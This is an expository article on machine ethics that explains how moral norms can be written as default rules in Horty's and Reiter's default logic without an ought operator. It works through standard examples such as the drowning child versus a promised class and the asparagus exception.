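# Encoding moral norms as defaults in machine ethics, without an ought operator

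## What are norms, ought operators and default rules?

A norm is a general standard of conduct, such as "keep your promises". People manage to follow norms without ever stating them exactly. A machine that has to reason with one needs it in a form that a program can process, and logicians have two quite different forms to offer. Take a case in which you have promised to return a book. Let A stand for "you promised to return the book" and B for "you return the book". The more familiar form uses an *ought operator*, a symbol O that stands before a sentence, so that OB reads "it ought to be that you return the book". The norm, applied to this case, becomes a formula:

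if A, then OB

The alternative is a *default rule*, or *default* for short, which is an inference that goes through unless something blocks it:

A → B

This means "from A, conclude B, unless B is inconsistent with what the reasoner already accepts". The rule contains no O, and its conclusion is just "you return the book", which could also be a prediction. Here it is part of a norm, which can hold even if you break your promise. John Horty, the philosopher who did most to develop this way of writing norms, works out what you ought to do from the conclusions that a whole set of such rules supports, so no single rule has to contain an ought.

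### Machine ethics

Much of the practical interest in these encodings comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build artificial moral agents, which are machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a May 2016 seminar where computer scientists, roboticists and philosophers reviewed the field. They explain that engineers used to keep autonomous machines safe by confining them to controlled environments, as with automated trains and factory arms, or by making them too weak to do much damage, as with robotic floor cleaners. Neither strategy suits a driverless car or a care robot, because it has to act among people and can physically hurt them.

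Designers can give such a machine some morality in two main ways. In the constraint-based or "top-down" approach, they choose a set of rules and build the machine to check its actions against them. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the usual illustration, though real guidance would need far more detailed norms. In the training or "bottom-up" approach, designers give a learning system many examples of moral decisions, each with the judgment they want, and the system learns the pattern. Hybrids also exist.

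Training spares the designers from having to formalise a moral theory. In exchange they need a large body of agreed examples, and even moral philosophers disagree about what the right judgments are. Fisher and colleagues add that a system which has learned its morality from data may be unable to explain why the actions it chooses are moral. Explicit rules do better here, and they also permit formal verification, that is, a mathematical proof that the machine's reasoning has the properties its designers intended. (Such a proof is only as good as the rules. A machine can conform perfectly to a bad norm.)

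Both O-formulas and defaults belong to the constraint-based approach, for which Fisher and colleagues list deontic logic and Horty's default logic as candidates. They acknowledge that moral rules are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another, and that nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality. Context and conflict matter most here because the two encodings handle them so differently.

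### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and related notions. It became an academic field with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. McNamara and Prakken recount in *Introduction* that von Wright noticed obligation and permission are related much as necessity and possibility are. Something is possible if it is not necessary that it fail to happen, and permitted if it is not obligatory that it fail to happen. If O stands for obligation and P for permission, PA is short for "not O(not A)".

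The best-known system that grew out of this idea is *standard deontic logic*, which interprets O using possible worlds, or complete ways things might go. Each world is assumed to have at least one ideal world, in which everything goes as the norms of the first world require. OA is true when A holds in all the ideal worlds, and PA is true when A holds in at least one of them. So "it ought to be that you return the book" (OB) is true if you return it in every ideal world. The actual world need not be one of the ideal worlds, so OB can be true even if you don't return the book. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, since whatever is necessary is also true.

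Two principles of this logic will matter later.

- **OA and OB together give O(A and B).** If A holds in every ideal world and B holds in every ideal world, then both hold in every ideal world. Logicians call this agglomeration.
- **OA rules out O(not A).** There is at least one ideal world. If OA and O(not A) were both true, A would be both true and false in it.

The first principle also follows from the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives a rule that makes every theorem of logic obligatory, and an axiom (K) on which O(if A then B) and OA yield OB. Since "if A, then if B, then A and B" is a theorem, it is obligatory. Applying K with OA and then with OB yields O(A and B). The second principle is itself an axiom. Both principles can be disputed. Many philosophers think that a genuine moral dilemma consists of two obligations that cannot both be met,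 and standard deontic logic rules out such dilemmas.

Exceptions cause a different problem. McNamara and Prakken give the example of a salt shaker. If you ask for my salt shaker, I ought to let you use it. It does not follow that I ought to let you use it if you ask and I know that it contains deadly poison. Yet it does follow with the "if … then" of classical logic, because a classical conditional that holds given A also holds given A and anything else. Deontic logicians have long known this, and many switched to a two-place operator, "it ought to be that B, given A", which does not allow the inference. An ought operator can therefore handle exceptions. The problem lies in the classical conditional, and default logic starts from that observation.

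### Conclusions that a reasoner can take back

The salt shaker problem arises because classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added. This suits mathematics, where no new axiom can undo a valid proof. Everyday reasoning is often *nonmonotonic*, because new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, imagines a lecturer who usually goes to work by bus. Asked in the morning how he will travel, he answers "by bus". At the stop he finds a notice that the drivers are on strike, and he drops the conclusion, although none of his earlier premises has turned out false.

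The lecturer needs a rule that he may apply as long as he has no information to the contrary. In classical logic, the exceptions would have to be written into the rule: if I have to go to work, and there is no strike, and I am not in a hurry, and the streets are not icy, then I take the bus. The list never ends, but Antoniou thinks the worse difficulty is that the lecturer would have to establish that every obstacle is absent before he could apply the rule. He would spend the morning phoning news agencies, and he would lose his job because he arrived in the afternoon.

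### Reiter's default rules

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised the best-known logic for default rules. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) describes the conclusions of these rules as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. The paper appeared in a special issue of a journal in 1980, alongside two others on related logics. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński credit the three papers with making nonmonotonic reasoning a distinct field.

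A default in Reiter's sense has three parts, which one can write as

A : J / B

A is the *prerequisite*, J the *justification* and B the *conclusion*. If the reasoner has established A, and J is consistent with what the reasoner accepts, then the reasoner may conclude B. J only has to be consistent; it doesn't have to be established, and despite its name it is not evidence for B. The shorter notation A → B stands for a *normal* default, A : B / B, in which the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence.

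Defaults need not describe what usually happens. In a tutorial that was not about ethics, Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence as a default that concludes "X is innocent" from "X stands accused", unless there is evidence against it. The reason for this rule is the harm of convicting an innocent person, so it would be a good rule even if most defendants were guilty. He also takes an example from German law, under which the state usually expels a foreigner who has committed a crime, with an exception for political refugees. His default concludes "expel X" from the prerequisite "X is a criminal and a foreigner", and a separate strict rule blocks it for political refugees. This default expresses a legal norm without an ought operator.

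A *default theory* consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. An *extension* is a stable set of conclusions that the theory supports. It contains the facts, whatever follows from them by ordinary logic, and the conclusion of every default that applies, and it contains nothing without such support. It is hard to say when a default applies, because its justification must be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up accepting, which itself depends on which defaults apply.

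Reiter accepted the circle and defined extensions as fixed points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) puts the definition as follows, apart from small changes of notation. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

1. contains W,
2. contains everything that follows logically from its own members, and
3. contains the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite is in Γ(S), provided that the negation of its justification is not in S.

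A set E is an extension if and only if Γ(E) = E. In practice, one guesses a set E, computes Γ(E) using E for the consistency checks, and sees whether the result equals E.

The stock example is "birds fly". Let W contain only "Tweety is a bird", and let D contain only the default bird → flies. Consider three guesses, each of them closed under logical consequence:

- *Tweety is a bird and flies.* The guess does not contain "Tweety does not fly", so the default applies and Γ returns the same set. This is an extension.
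- *Tweety is a bird*, and nothing about flying. Again nothing blocks the default, so Γ adds "Tweety flies" and returns a larger set. The guess left out something that the theory supports.
- *Tweety is a bird and does not fly.* Now the guess blocks the default, and Γ returns only "Tweety is a bird". The guess contained something that the theory does not support.

The theory therefore has exactly one extension, and in it Tweety flies. If we add to W the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, then "Tweety does not fly" belongs to every set that could pass the test. This blocks the default, so the conclusion that Tweety flies no longer follows, even though all the original premises remain.

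Some theories have no extension. For example, a default with an empty prerequisite, the justification J and the conclusion "not J" contradicts its own justification if applied, but nothing blocks it if it is left unapplied. Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension if all its defaults are normal, which is a good reason to write norms in the form A → B. However, normal defaults can chain to produce unwarranted conclusions. Antoniou considers Bill, a high school dropout, and two normal defaults: dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Together they yield that Bill has a job, which nobody should infer from his having dropped out. Adding "and is not a dropout" to the justification of the second default stops the chain, but that default is then no longer normal. Alternatively, one can keep the simple form and add a priority order on the defaults.

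### Credulous and skeptical conclusions

Theories with several extensions raise a harder question. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so W contains "Nixon is a Quaker" and "Nixon is a Republican", and D contains two defaults:

Quaker → pacifist

Republican → not pacifist

If we apply the first default first, we conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the second default. If we start with the second, it blocks the first. Each order therefore leads to a different extension. A set that leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist is not a third extension, because it blocks neither default, so Γ applied to it would return both conclusions.

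A *credulous* reasoner concludes from such a theory whatever belongs to at least one extension, while a *skeptical* reasoner concludes only what belongs to every extension. On the credulous reading, it follows both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, while on the skeptical reading neither follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the credulous style with practical reasoning, where it helps to see all the defensible options before other considerations settle the choice. It connects the skeptical style with deciding what to believe.

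The two readings also differ in their logic. Credulous conclusions can contradict one another, and they cannot always be joined with "and". "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" are both credulous conclusions, but their conjunction is not, since no extension contains a contradiction. An "ought" that worked like this would violate both of the principles picked out above from standard deontic logic, which is why the credulous reading appeals to people who believe in moral dilemmas. Skeptical conclusions obey both principles, as long as the facts are consistent and the defaults are normal.

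The skeptical reading also has an odd result. Suppose that doves are typically political and that hawks are too. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, so he is political in both. The skeptical reading therefore accepts "Nixon is political", although each argument for it relies on a step that doesn't hold in the other extension. Logicians call this a floating conclusion and disagree about whether to accept it. Horty holds that floating conclusions are acceptable where drawing conclusions is valuable and mistakes do little harm, but that a reasoner should avoid them as errors become more serious.

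## How is a norm written as a default, and where does the ought come from?

A version of credulous reasoning appeared in moral philosophy before Reiter published his logic. In 1973 Bas van Fraassen criticized standard deontic logic for ruling out moral dilemmas and sketched an alternative that derives oughts from a set of imperatives. In papers from 1993 and 1994, Horty showed that default logic can reproduce this derivation exactly, and he later developed his theory of norms from that translation.

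### Van Fraassen's imperatives

An imperative such as "Honour your father!" is neither true nor false, but once some imperatives are in force, the statement that you ought to honour your father can be either. In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen (2007) holds that deontic logic has to account for these ought statements. Van Fraassen wanted a definition of when they are true that still makes sense if the imperatives conflict.

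He gives each possible world a *score*, which is the set of imperatives that people obey in that world. Then:

OA is true if and only if A holds in some world whose score is not contained in the score of any world where A fails.

In other words, you can obey some set of the imperatives together, but only by making A true. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) discusses the pair "Honour your father or your mother!" and "Do not honour your mother!" If you honour only your father, you obey both. If you don't honour your father, you disobey the first by honouring neither parent, or the second by honouring your mother. So you ought to honour your father, although neither imperative requires this by itself.

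Horty turns each imperative !B (B is commanded) into the default ⊤ → B. Since ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, the default's condition is always met. With an empty set of facts, OA is true on van Fraassen's definition if and only if A belongs to at least one extension of the resulting default theory.

With no facts to start from, a reasoner can build an extension by applying the defaults one after another until each remaining one would contradict the conclusions so far. Every extension arises this way, so each corresponds to a set of imperatives that you can obey together, but not if you add another. If some smaller set requires A, you can enlarge it to one of these, which will still require A. Van Fraassen's oughts are thus the credulous conclusions of a simple default theory.

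Standard deontic logic is a special case. If all the imperatives can be obeyed at once, there is only one extension, and whatever follows from their joint content ought to be the case. Hansen notes that an O defined this way obeys the principles of standard deontic logic. But if the imperatives conflict, the same definition makes everything obligatory, even the impossible, because anything follows from a contradiction. This is why the approach uses consistent subsets of the imperatives.

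Van Fraassen wondered whether one could state this logic for ought-statements alone, or only in "a language in which we can talk directly about the imperatives as well". Van der Torre and Tan show why the question is hard. To get from O(father or mother), which says you ought to honour your father or your mother, and O(not mother) to O(father), we need to join two oughts with "and", at least when the result is consistent. We also want OA to imply O(A or B). Suppose you face a dilemma, Op and O(not p). From Op we get O(father or p). Joining this with O(not p) gives O(father and not p), which is consistent, and from there we get O(father). Any dilemma would therefore oblige you to honour your father, or to do anything else we put in place of "father".

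O(father or mother) comes from an actual imperative, while O(father or p) only follows from !p, but the two have the same form and neither shows where it came from. Van der Torre and Tan therefore use two ought operators with different rules, one for premises and one for conclusions. Horty's translation doesn't need two operators, because it keeps the imperatives as defaults. The defaults ⊤ → p and ⊤ → not p have two extensions, and neither contains "you honour your father".

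### Horty's definitions

Van Fraassen's imperatives were unconditional, and he said he did not know how conditional ones behave. Most norms have conditions, which fit naturally in the prerequisite of a default. Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*, combines such defaults with a priority order. Thomason's (2012) review, which has the same title, notes that Horty can state the logic fairly simply because he moves most of the complications to the final chapters and appendices. The definitions below are the simple version.

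Suppose you have promised to teach a class this afternoon. On the way you see a child drowning in a pond. You can hold the class (C) or rescue the child (R), but not both. The facts W are

promise, drowning, not (C and R)

and the set D contains two defaults:

δ₁: promise → C

δ₂: drowning → R

The order < ranks δ₂ above δ₁, which Horty writes δ₁ < δ₂. (Hansen uses the same symbol but puts the more important norm on the left.) The whole theory is Δ = ⟨W, D, <⟩.

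A **scenario** S is any subset of D, and represents a choice of defaults to rely on. Here the scenarios are the empty scenario ∅, {δ₁}, {δ₂} and {δ₁, δ₂}. The remaining definitions are used to find out which choice is good. Premise(δ) is the part of a default before the arrow, Conclusion(δ) is the part after it, and Conclusion(S) is the set of conclusions of all the defaults in S. A ⊢ B means that B follows from A by ordinary logic.

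A default is **triggered** in S if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of S:

Triggered(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conclusion(S) ⊢ Premise(δ)}

You did promise, and a child is drowning, so both defaults are triggered in every scenario.

A default is **conflicted** in S if the facts and the conclusions of S already imply that its conclusion is false:

Conflicted(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conclusion(S) ⊢ not Conclusion(δ)}

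If you rely on δ₁, you conclude C. C rules out rescuing the child, so δ₂ is conflicted in {δ₁}. For the same reason, δ₁ is conflicted in {δ₂}.

A default is **defeated** in S if some triggered default of higher priority points the other way:

Defeated(S) = {δ in D : there is a δ′ in Triggered(S) such that δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conclusion(δ′)} ⊢ not Conclusion(δ)}

The child's danger defeats the promise in all four scenarios because the stronger default, δ₂, only has to be triggered. It does not have to belong to S, so a reasoner can't protect δ₁ by leaving δ₂ out of S.

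A default is **binding** in S if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated. A scenario is **stable** if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it:

S = Binding(S)

This is a fixed point, like Reiter's extensions, and one can find it by the same guess-and-check method, except that one guesses a set of defaults.

| Scenario S | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
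|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |

The empty scenario fails because it leaves out δ₂, which is neither conflicted nor defeated. The scenario {δ₁} fails because δ₁ is defeated. The scenario {δ₁, δ₂} fails because it implies that you do two things you cannot do together. Everything follows from that contradiction, including the negation of each conclusion, so both defaults are conflicted. Only {δ₂} is stable. Without the ranking, nothing would defeat δ₁, so {δ₁} would also be stable and the theory would have two extensions, as the Nixon theory does.

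Horty calls the scenarios that an ideal reasoner could adopt **proper**. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which both use his theory to design artificial agents, define a proper scenario as a stable one. This works for most examples, but it allows defaults that support themselves. If W is empty and D contains only A → A, the scenario containing this default is stable because its conclusion triggers it, yet nothing in the facts supports A. Horty's full definition therefore also requires every default in the scenario to be reachable step by step from W. Reiter gets the same effect by taking the smallest set that meets his conditions.

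The **extension** of a proper scenario S is everything that follows from W ∪ Conclusion(S). In the example, it contains "you rescue the child", "you do not hold the class" and the three facts.

### A ranking can have surprising results

In the pond example the ranking does what one would expect. Hansen describes a harder case. You are going to a party. An acquaintance asks you to have a drink with him if you go. Your best friend tells you to do the driving if you go. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your mother's instruction ranks highest and your acquaintance's lowest. As defaults, from lowest to highest, these are:

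party → drink

party → drive

drink → not drive

Hansen finds it quite clear that you should drive and refuse the drink, since this disappoints only the acquaintance, the least important of the three people. Horty's definitions give a different answer. If you rely only on your friend's default, the scenario is not stable, because the acquaintance's default is also triggered and nothing conflicts with it or defeats it. If you rely on both, "drink" triggers your mother's default, which defeats your friend's. The only stable scenario contains the acquaintance's default and your mother's, so you drink and don't drive, which disappoints your friend even though he ranks above the acquaintance.

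This happens because one default can defeat another only if their conclusions exclude each other, given the facts. Drinking and driving do not exclude each other, so your friend's default cannot defeat the acquaintance's, however much higher it ranks. One can defend the result by saying that the only objection to the drink is what follows from accepting it. Still, anybody who ranks norms this way has to check how they combine, because comparing them two at a time isn't enough.

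### From extensions to oughts

The theory about the pond contains three sentences about what has happened and what is possible, two rules whose conclusions are "you hold the class" and "you rescue the child", and a ranking of the rules. There is no O in any of this. The ought enters through a definition that applies to the finished result:

O(Y) follows from Δ if and only if Y belongs to the extension of Δ.

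Since R is in the extension, O(R) follows, and you ought to rescue the child. This is a statement about the theory as a whole. If you keep both rules word for word and reverse the ranking, O(R) gives way to O(C). When a theory has several extensions, one has to decide whether Y must be in at least one of them (the conflict account) or in all of them (the disjunctive account). The pond example has only one, so the two accounts agree. (Readers who go on to the two papers on artificial agents should know that *Acting for the Right Reasons* and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* both use "conflict account" for the version that requires every extension.)

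The idea of reasoning about commands with ordinary sentences is older than default logic. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, traces it to the logician Walter Dubislav, who called it a trick. One describes a world in which people have done what the authority demands, draws an ordinary conclusion from that description, and reads the conclusion as something the authority also demands. For example, "Thou shalt not kill" gives us a description of a world in which no human being kills another. In that world Cain does not kill Abel, so Cain shall not kill Abel. Horty's definition works in much the same way, except that default logic first selects which norms to imagine obeyed.

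That selection helps with an old problem for Dubislav's method. Suppose the command is to support your aged parents, and you can do so only by robbing somebody. In the imagined world you support your parents, so you rob somebody, and the method returns "Rob somebody!". A default theory that contains only the norm about parents has the same flaw. If the machine's designers also include a higher-ranked default against robbery, it defeats the norm about parents, and "you rob somebody" drops out of the extension. The theory doesn't supply this second norm, so the designers have to add it themselves.

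Every fact in W belongs to the extension, so the definition of O(Y) has the seemingly absurd consequence that a child ought to be drowning. Hansen answers a similar complaint in his paper on conditional imperatives, using the example "if you hit someone, apologise to him". Given that you have hit someone, his definition makes it true that you ought to have hit him and to apologise. He replies that no imperative requires the blow. The ought-statement only describes what will be true if you satisfy every imperative that applies in the circumstances, and the blow is one of those circumstances. This reply works as long as we keep the norms separate from the oughts derived from them. It is less adequate if the machine then acts on the list of oughts, and it leaves open what to do when one of the facts is the breach of a norm.

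Horty also uses defaults to define reasons. On his definition, the premise of a triggered default is a reason for its conclusion. Thomason summarises this by saying that reasons are the premises of the defaults a reasoner uses, which is slightly too narrow for the pond example. There, the default about the promise is triggered, but you don't use it because it isn't in the stable scenario. Your promise is still a reason to teach the class, though a defeated one.

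### Conditional oughts

Often we want to know what somebody ought to do *if* something is the case. Horty evaluates such a statement by adding the condition to the facts. Write O(Y/X) for "it ought to be that Y, given X". Then

O(Y/X) follows from ⟨W, D, <⟩ if and only if Y belongs to the extension of ⟨W ∪ {X}, D, <⟩.

Before you reach the pond, W does not contain "drowning". Only the promise is triggered, so {δ₁} is the stable scenario and O(C) follows, meaning that you ought to hold the class. To find out what you ought to do given that a child is drowning, we add "drowning" to W and calculate again. The extension now contains R and not C, so O(R/drowning) follows. O(C/drowning) does not, so it isn't true that you ought to hold the class given that a child is drowning. The classical "if … then" did not allow this kind of exception in the salt shaker example, but defaults allow it without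 a special clause about drowning children in the norm on promises.

The added condition can trigger defaults, and it also serves as a premise when the reasoner works out what those defaults require. Hansen's example is the instruction "if you have a cold, either stay in bed or wear a scarf". Suppose the condition is that you have a cold and are not staying in bed. The cold triggers the default, which concludes that you stay in bed or wear a scarf. The second half of the condition rules out staying in bed, so you ought to wear a scarf.

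This method does not support reasoning by cases. Suppose a rescue robot has two norms, to call for help if someone is drowning and to call for help if there is a fire. It learns that one of the two is happening but not which. "Drowning or fire" implies neither "drowning" nor "fire", so it triggers neither default, and no ought to call for help follows. One could fix this by having the robot consider every complete way of filling in the condition and keep the oughts that hold in all of them. But Hansen proves that if the robot also uses each filled-in case as a premise, a conditional norm behaves exactly like a command to make a classical conditional true.

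That is a serious drawback, because a classical conditional also works backwards, from a false consequent to a false antecedent. "If the police stop you, show your driving licence" becomes a command to make it true that either the police do not stop you or you show your licence. If you have no licence, you can obey only by making sure the police don't stop you, which is not what the speaker meant. Hansen concludes that we apparently have to choose between reasoning by cases and using the circumstances as premises. Horty's definition uses the circumstances as premises. The robot's designers could still add a third norm for "drowning or fire" if they foresaw the combination.

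There is one more way to meet the condition of a norm. Because a default is triggered by the facts together with the conclusions of the scenario, one norm can trigger another. Hansen imagines that your job requires you to develop novel methods, and that if you develop them you owe it to yourself to apply for a bonus. As defaults:

⊤ → you develop new methods

you develop new methods → you apply for the bonus

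The first conclusion triggers the second default, so you ought to apply for the bonus. This is strange if you might never invent anything. Deontic logicians disagree about whether to allow such chains. Those who allow them can say that you ought to *invent and apply*, and that "you ought to apply" sounds wrong only because it leaves out the inventing. They compare it to inferring "you ought to jump" from "you ought to put on your parachute and jump".

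*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) distinguishes conditional obligations with a factual condition (if B is the case, D ought to be the case) from those with a deontic condition (if B *ought* to be the case, D ought to be the case). The plain notation B → D does not separate them, because its premise is just B, which a reasoner may have reached by observing the world or by applying another norm.

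### A default is a rule

The trouble with the driving licence came from treating a conditional norm as something that could be true. A classical "if A, then B" excludes the case in which A is true and B is false, so anyone who accepts it and learns that B is false has to conclude that A is false. A default permits a step from A to B under certain conditions, but not from the falsity of B to the falsity of A. If you have no driving licence, the default "police stop you → you show your licence" is not triggered until the police stop you.

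*A logic for default deontic reasoning* accordingly describes a default as a domain-specific inference rule. The inference rules of ordinary logic, such as the one that takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", apply to any subject, whereas the step from "you promised" to "you hold the class" belongs to a particular morality. Both kinds of rule act on sentences but are not sentences themselves. The sentences are in W and the extensions, and the defaults are in D.

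This fits the view that norms have no truth value. In the 1930s the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out that people seem to draw imperative conclusions from imperative premises, even though logical inference is normally defined for sentences that can be true or false, and imperatives can be neither. Hansen denies that people draw such conclusions. In his view we only reason about what ought to be done *according to* given imperatives, and statements about that are true or false. Horty's theory has the same structure. The norms are part of the input, and the reasoner never infers them. The output consists of ordinary sentences, from which the oughts are read off.

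Not everyone accepts the premise. The logician Jerzy Kalinowski observed that people call it true that slander is prohibited, and would do so whatever legislators had enacted. Hansen thinks this confuses truth with a society's recognition of a norm as valid. The encoding does not depend on who is right, because someone who believes in moral truths can also write them as defaults, though they will not be able to express everything they want to say about those truths.

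Only sentences can be negated or built into larger sentences, and a default such as promise → C is not a sentence. "It is false that promises ought to be kept" therefore has no counterpart of the form "not (promise → C)". Nor can one write "either promises bind or contracts do" as a choice between two defaults, or put a default inside "Anna believes that …" or "if the law requires that …". A designer who rejects a norm can delete it from D, but this changes the theory and does not state the rejection within it.

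The derived oughts are only slightly more flexible. We can say that O(C) does not follow from the pond theory, but we say this in English, about the theory, and the statement cannot serve as the premise of a further default. A norm such as "if someone ought to pay and has not paid, send a reminder" therefore needs a different treatment, because its condition contains an ought. Horty partly overcomes this limit by naming defaults, so that we can at least write sentences about which default ranks above which.

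## Why leave the ought operator out?

Nobody can negate a default or put it inside a larger sentence, so a designer who writes norms as defaults gives up some expressive power. In return, defaults handle exceptions well, they suit the view that norms are neither true nor false, and they name the consideration behind an act. They may also let a single mechanism serve for facts and for duties. (Their tolerance of moral conflict is a further attraction, and a more disputed one.)

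Writing a norm as a default instead of a formula is one choice, and leaving the ought operator O out of that default is another. The norm about promises can be written as promise → B, which we can call the *operator-free encoding*, or as promise → OB, the *explicit encoding*. The explicit encoding is also a default and can also give way to exceptions. An argument for defaults is therefore not yet an argument for leaving out the ought operator, and Horty argues mainly for defaults.

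### Exceptions

Horty's standard example comes from table manners. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, sets it out as three rules:

1. You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

A child who knows only the ban on eating with fingers will assume it covers asparagus. The child is right to do so, because every real meal has features not specified in the rule, and a rule that lapsed whenever a new feature turned up could not guide anybody. Once the child learns the rule about asparagus, the ban should stop applying to asparagus, but the rule about where to put the napkin should still apply.

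So we want to carry a norm over to more specific circumstances unless something we know rules this out. A monotonic logic cannot do this, because if we can derive "no fingers, given asparagus" from the ban alone, we can still derive it after we add the rule about asparagus. By itself, the two-place operator "it ought to be that B, given A" is too restrictive. It does not allow the step about fingers, but it does not allow the step from "napkin" to "napkin, given asparagus" either.

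As defaults, the rules are

δ₁: ⊤ → no fingers

δ₂: ⊤ → napkin

δ₃: asparagus → fingers

with δ₁ < δ₃, because the rule about asparagus is more specific. At a meal without asparagus, δ₁ and δ₂ are binding. If we add "asparagus" to the facts, δ₃ is triggered and defeats δ₁, but it does not affect δ₂. The only proper scenario is {δ₂, δ₃}, so you ought to use your fingers and your napkin.

The argument from exceptions is that useful norms have exceptions, and that a classical conditional has to list them all while a default does not. This is correct, but the designers still have to enter the exception somewhere. Here they entered it twice, as δ₃ and as the ranking δ₁ < δ₃. Without the ranking there would be two extensions, one with fingers and one without. If the designers had never thought of asparagus, the machine would apply the ban. The advantage of defaults is that the designers can allow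 for artichokes by adding another default and another ranking, without rewriting the ban.

The explicit encoding has the same advantage. With ⊤ → O(no fingers) and asparagus → O(fingers), the second default can defeat the first, provided O(fingers) and O(no fingers) are incompatible. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that makes them incompatible. The operator-free encoding doesn't need this axiom, because "fingers" and "no fingers" already contradict each other.

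### Horty's comparison with the classical semantics

Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, compares defaults with what he calls the classical semantics for "ought". This is Angelika Kratzer's version of the possible-worlds account that most linguists accept. On this account, norms or ideals rank the possible worlds, and what ought to be the case is whatever holds in the best of them.

Horty concedes a good deal to the classical semantics. According to *Deontic Modality Today*, Finlay and Schroeder's (2014) introduction to the journal issue that contains his paper, he shows that it can smoothly accommodate both conflicts between norms and priorities among them. The point about conflicts is less surprising given that van Fraassen had defined oughts using possible worlds and their scores, and Horty had himself reproduced those oughts with defaults. But he thinks defaults offer a more promising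 treatment of conditional oughts, on a reading he calls "resultant", and are decisively better for reasoning about priorities.

The asparagus example shows what can go wrong with conditional oughts. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but you ought to if you are served asparagus. On the classical account, the first norm means that you don't eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds overall, and the second means that you do in all the best worlds where you are served asparagus. If you were served asparagus in one of the best worlds overall, that world would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so in it you would both eat with your fingers and not eat with them. Therefore you are not served asparagus in any of the best worlds overall, which means that you ought not to be served asparagus.

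The semantics forbids asparagus only because it is an exception to a rule, though nobody meant to forbid it. Horty remarks that being served cold asparagus hardly seems "the sort of thing that should force us to consider nonideal worlds". But in the passage that Parent quotes, Horty admits that he has no argument that the classical approach cannot solve the problem. He says only that he has not seen it done and is skeptical. Parent tries to do this with a system that keeps the ought operator and does not forbid asparagus, but the system needs a second ranking of worlds, by how normal they are.

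Defaults let a machine reason about which norms take priority. Suppose a hospital robot receives conflicting instructions from the ward and the pharmacy. A hospital rule gives the pharmacy precedence on medicines, except in an emergency. The robot has to work out which instruction ranks higher before it can work out what it ought to do, and its reasoning about the ranking is also open to exceptions. Because Horty gives defaults names, a ranking statement such as "δ₁ < δ₂" can be the conclusion of another default. In a possible-worlds account, the ranking is normally part of the set-up. One could add a theory of where the ranking comes from, but that theory would need something like defaults.

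Neither advantage depends on leaving "ought" out of the language. The classical semantics and Horty's default semantics are rival accounts of what makes an ought-statement true, and both assume there are such statements. The two accounts may be compatible. Cariani's *Default Premise Semantics for Anankastic Conditionals* combines the standard account with Horty's defaults to explain sentences such as "if you want to catch the early train, you ought to leave now".

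### Norms without truth values

Another argument is that norms may be neither true nor false. If so, it seems a mistake to write them as formulas, which can be true or false. A rule of inference seems more suitable because it is also neither true nor false.

The background is Jørgensen's dilemma, a puzzle about imperatives. Three responses are possible: there is no logic of norms, norms have truth values, or logic does not depend on truth.

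In 1999 the logician David Makinson restated the puzzle as a problem about deontic logic in particular. Philosophers widely accept that norms direct people and do not describe anything, yet deontic logicians go on working with formulas that have truth values as if this made no difference. Makinson's question was how to rebuild deontic logic so that it respects the distinction. (His own answer, developed with Leendert van der Torre, is input/output logic, which also treats norms as rules.)

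Encoding norms as defaults gives an answer of this kind, because the norm remains a rule and only the ought-statement derived from it is true or false.

This is a good reason to separate norms from statements about what they require, but a weaker reason to leave out the ought operator. Van Fraassen also separated the two, and he used possible worlds and an ought operator even though his imperatives have no truth values. Parent notes that Makinson himself discussed how the dilemma relates to methods that rank worlds by the norms people breach in them. The norms used in Parent's ranking don't have to be true either, and he has to prove that the corresponding ought-statements are true under certain conditions.

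The explicit encoding passes the same test. The default promise → OB is a rule and has no truth value. Because its conclusion has one, we have to read the conclusion as a report of what the norms require, not as a norm.

### Naming the reason

Suppose you miss a lecture you were meant to teach because you are rescuing a child from a pond, and a student later asks why. "Because a child was drowning" gives the reason, while "Because I ought to have rescued a child" states only a verdict. The formula O(R) likewise contains only the verdict, whereas the default drowning → R also includes the reason for it. The default therefore seems better for a machine that should be able to justify itself.

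The default theory also preserves the overridden reason. A program that computes the proper scenario can report that the drowning was a reason for the rescue, that the promise was a reason for holding the class, and that the rescue had priority. You owe the students an apology because of the promise, which a list containing only O(R) would omit.

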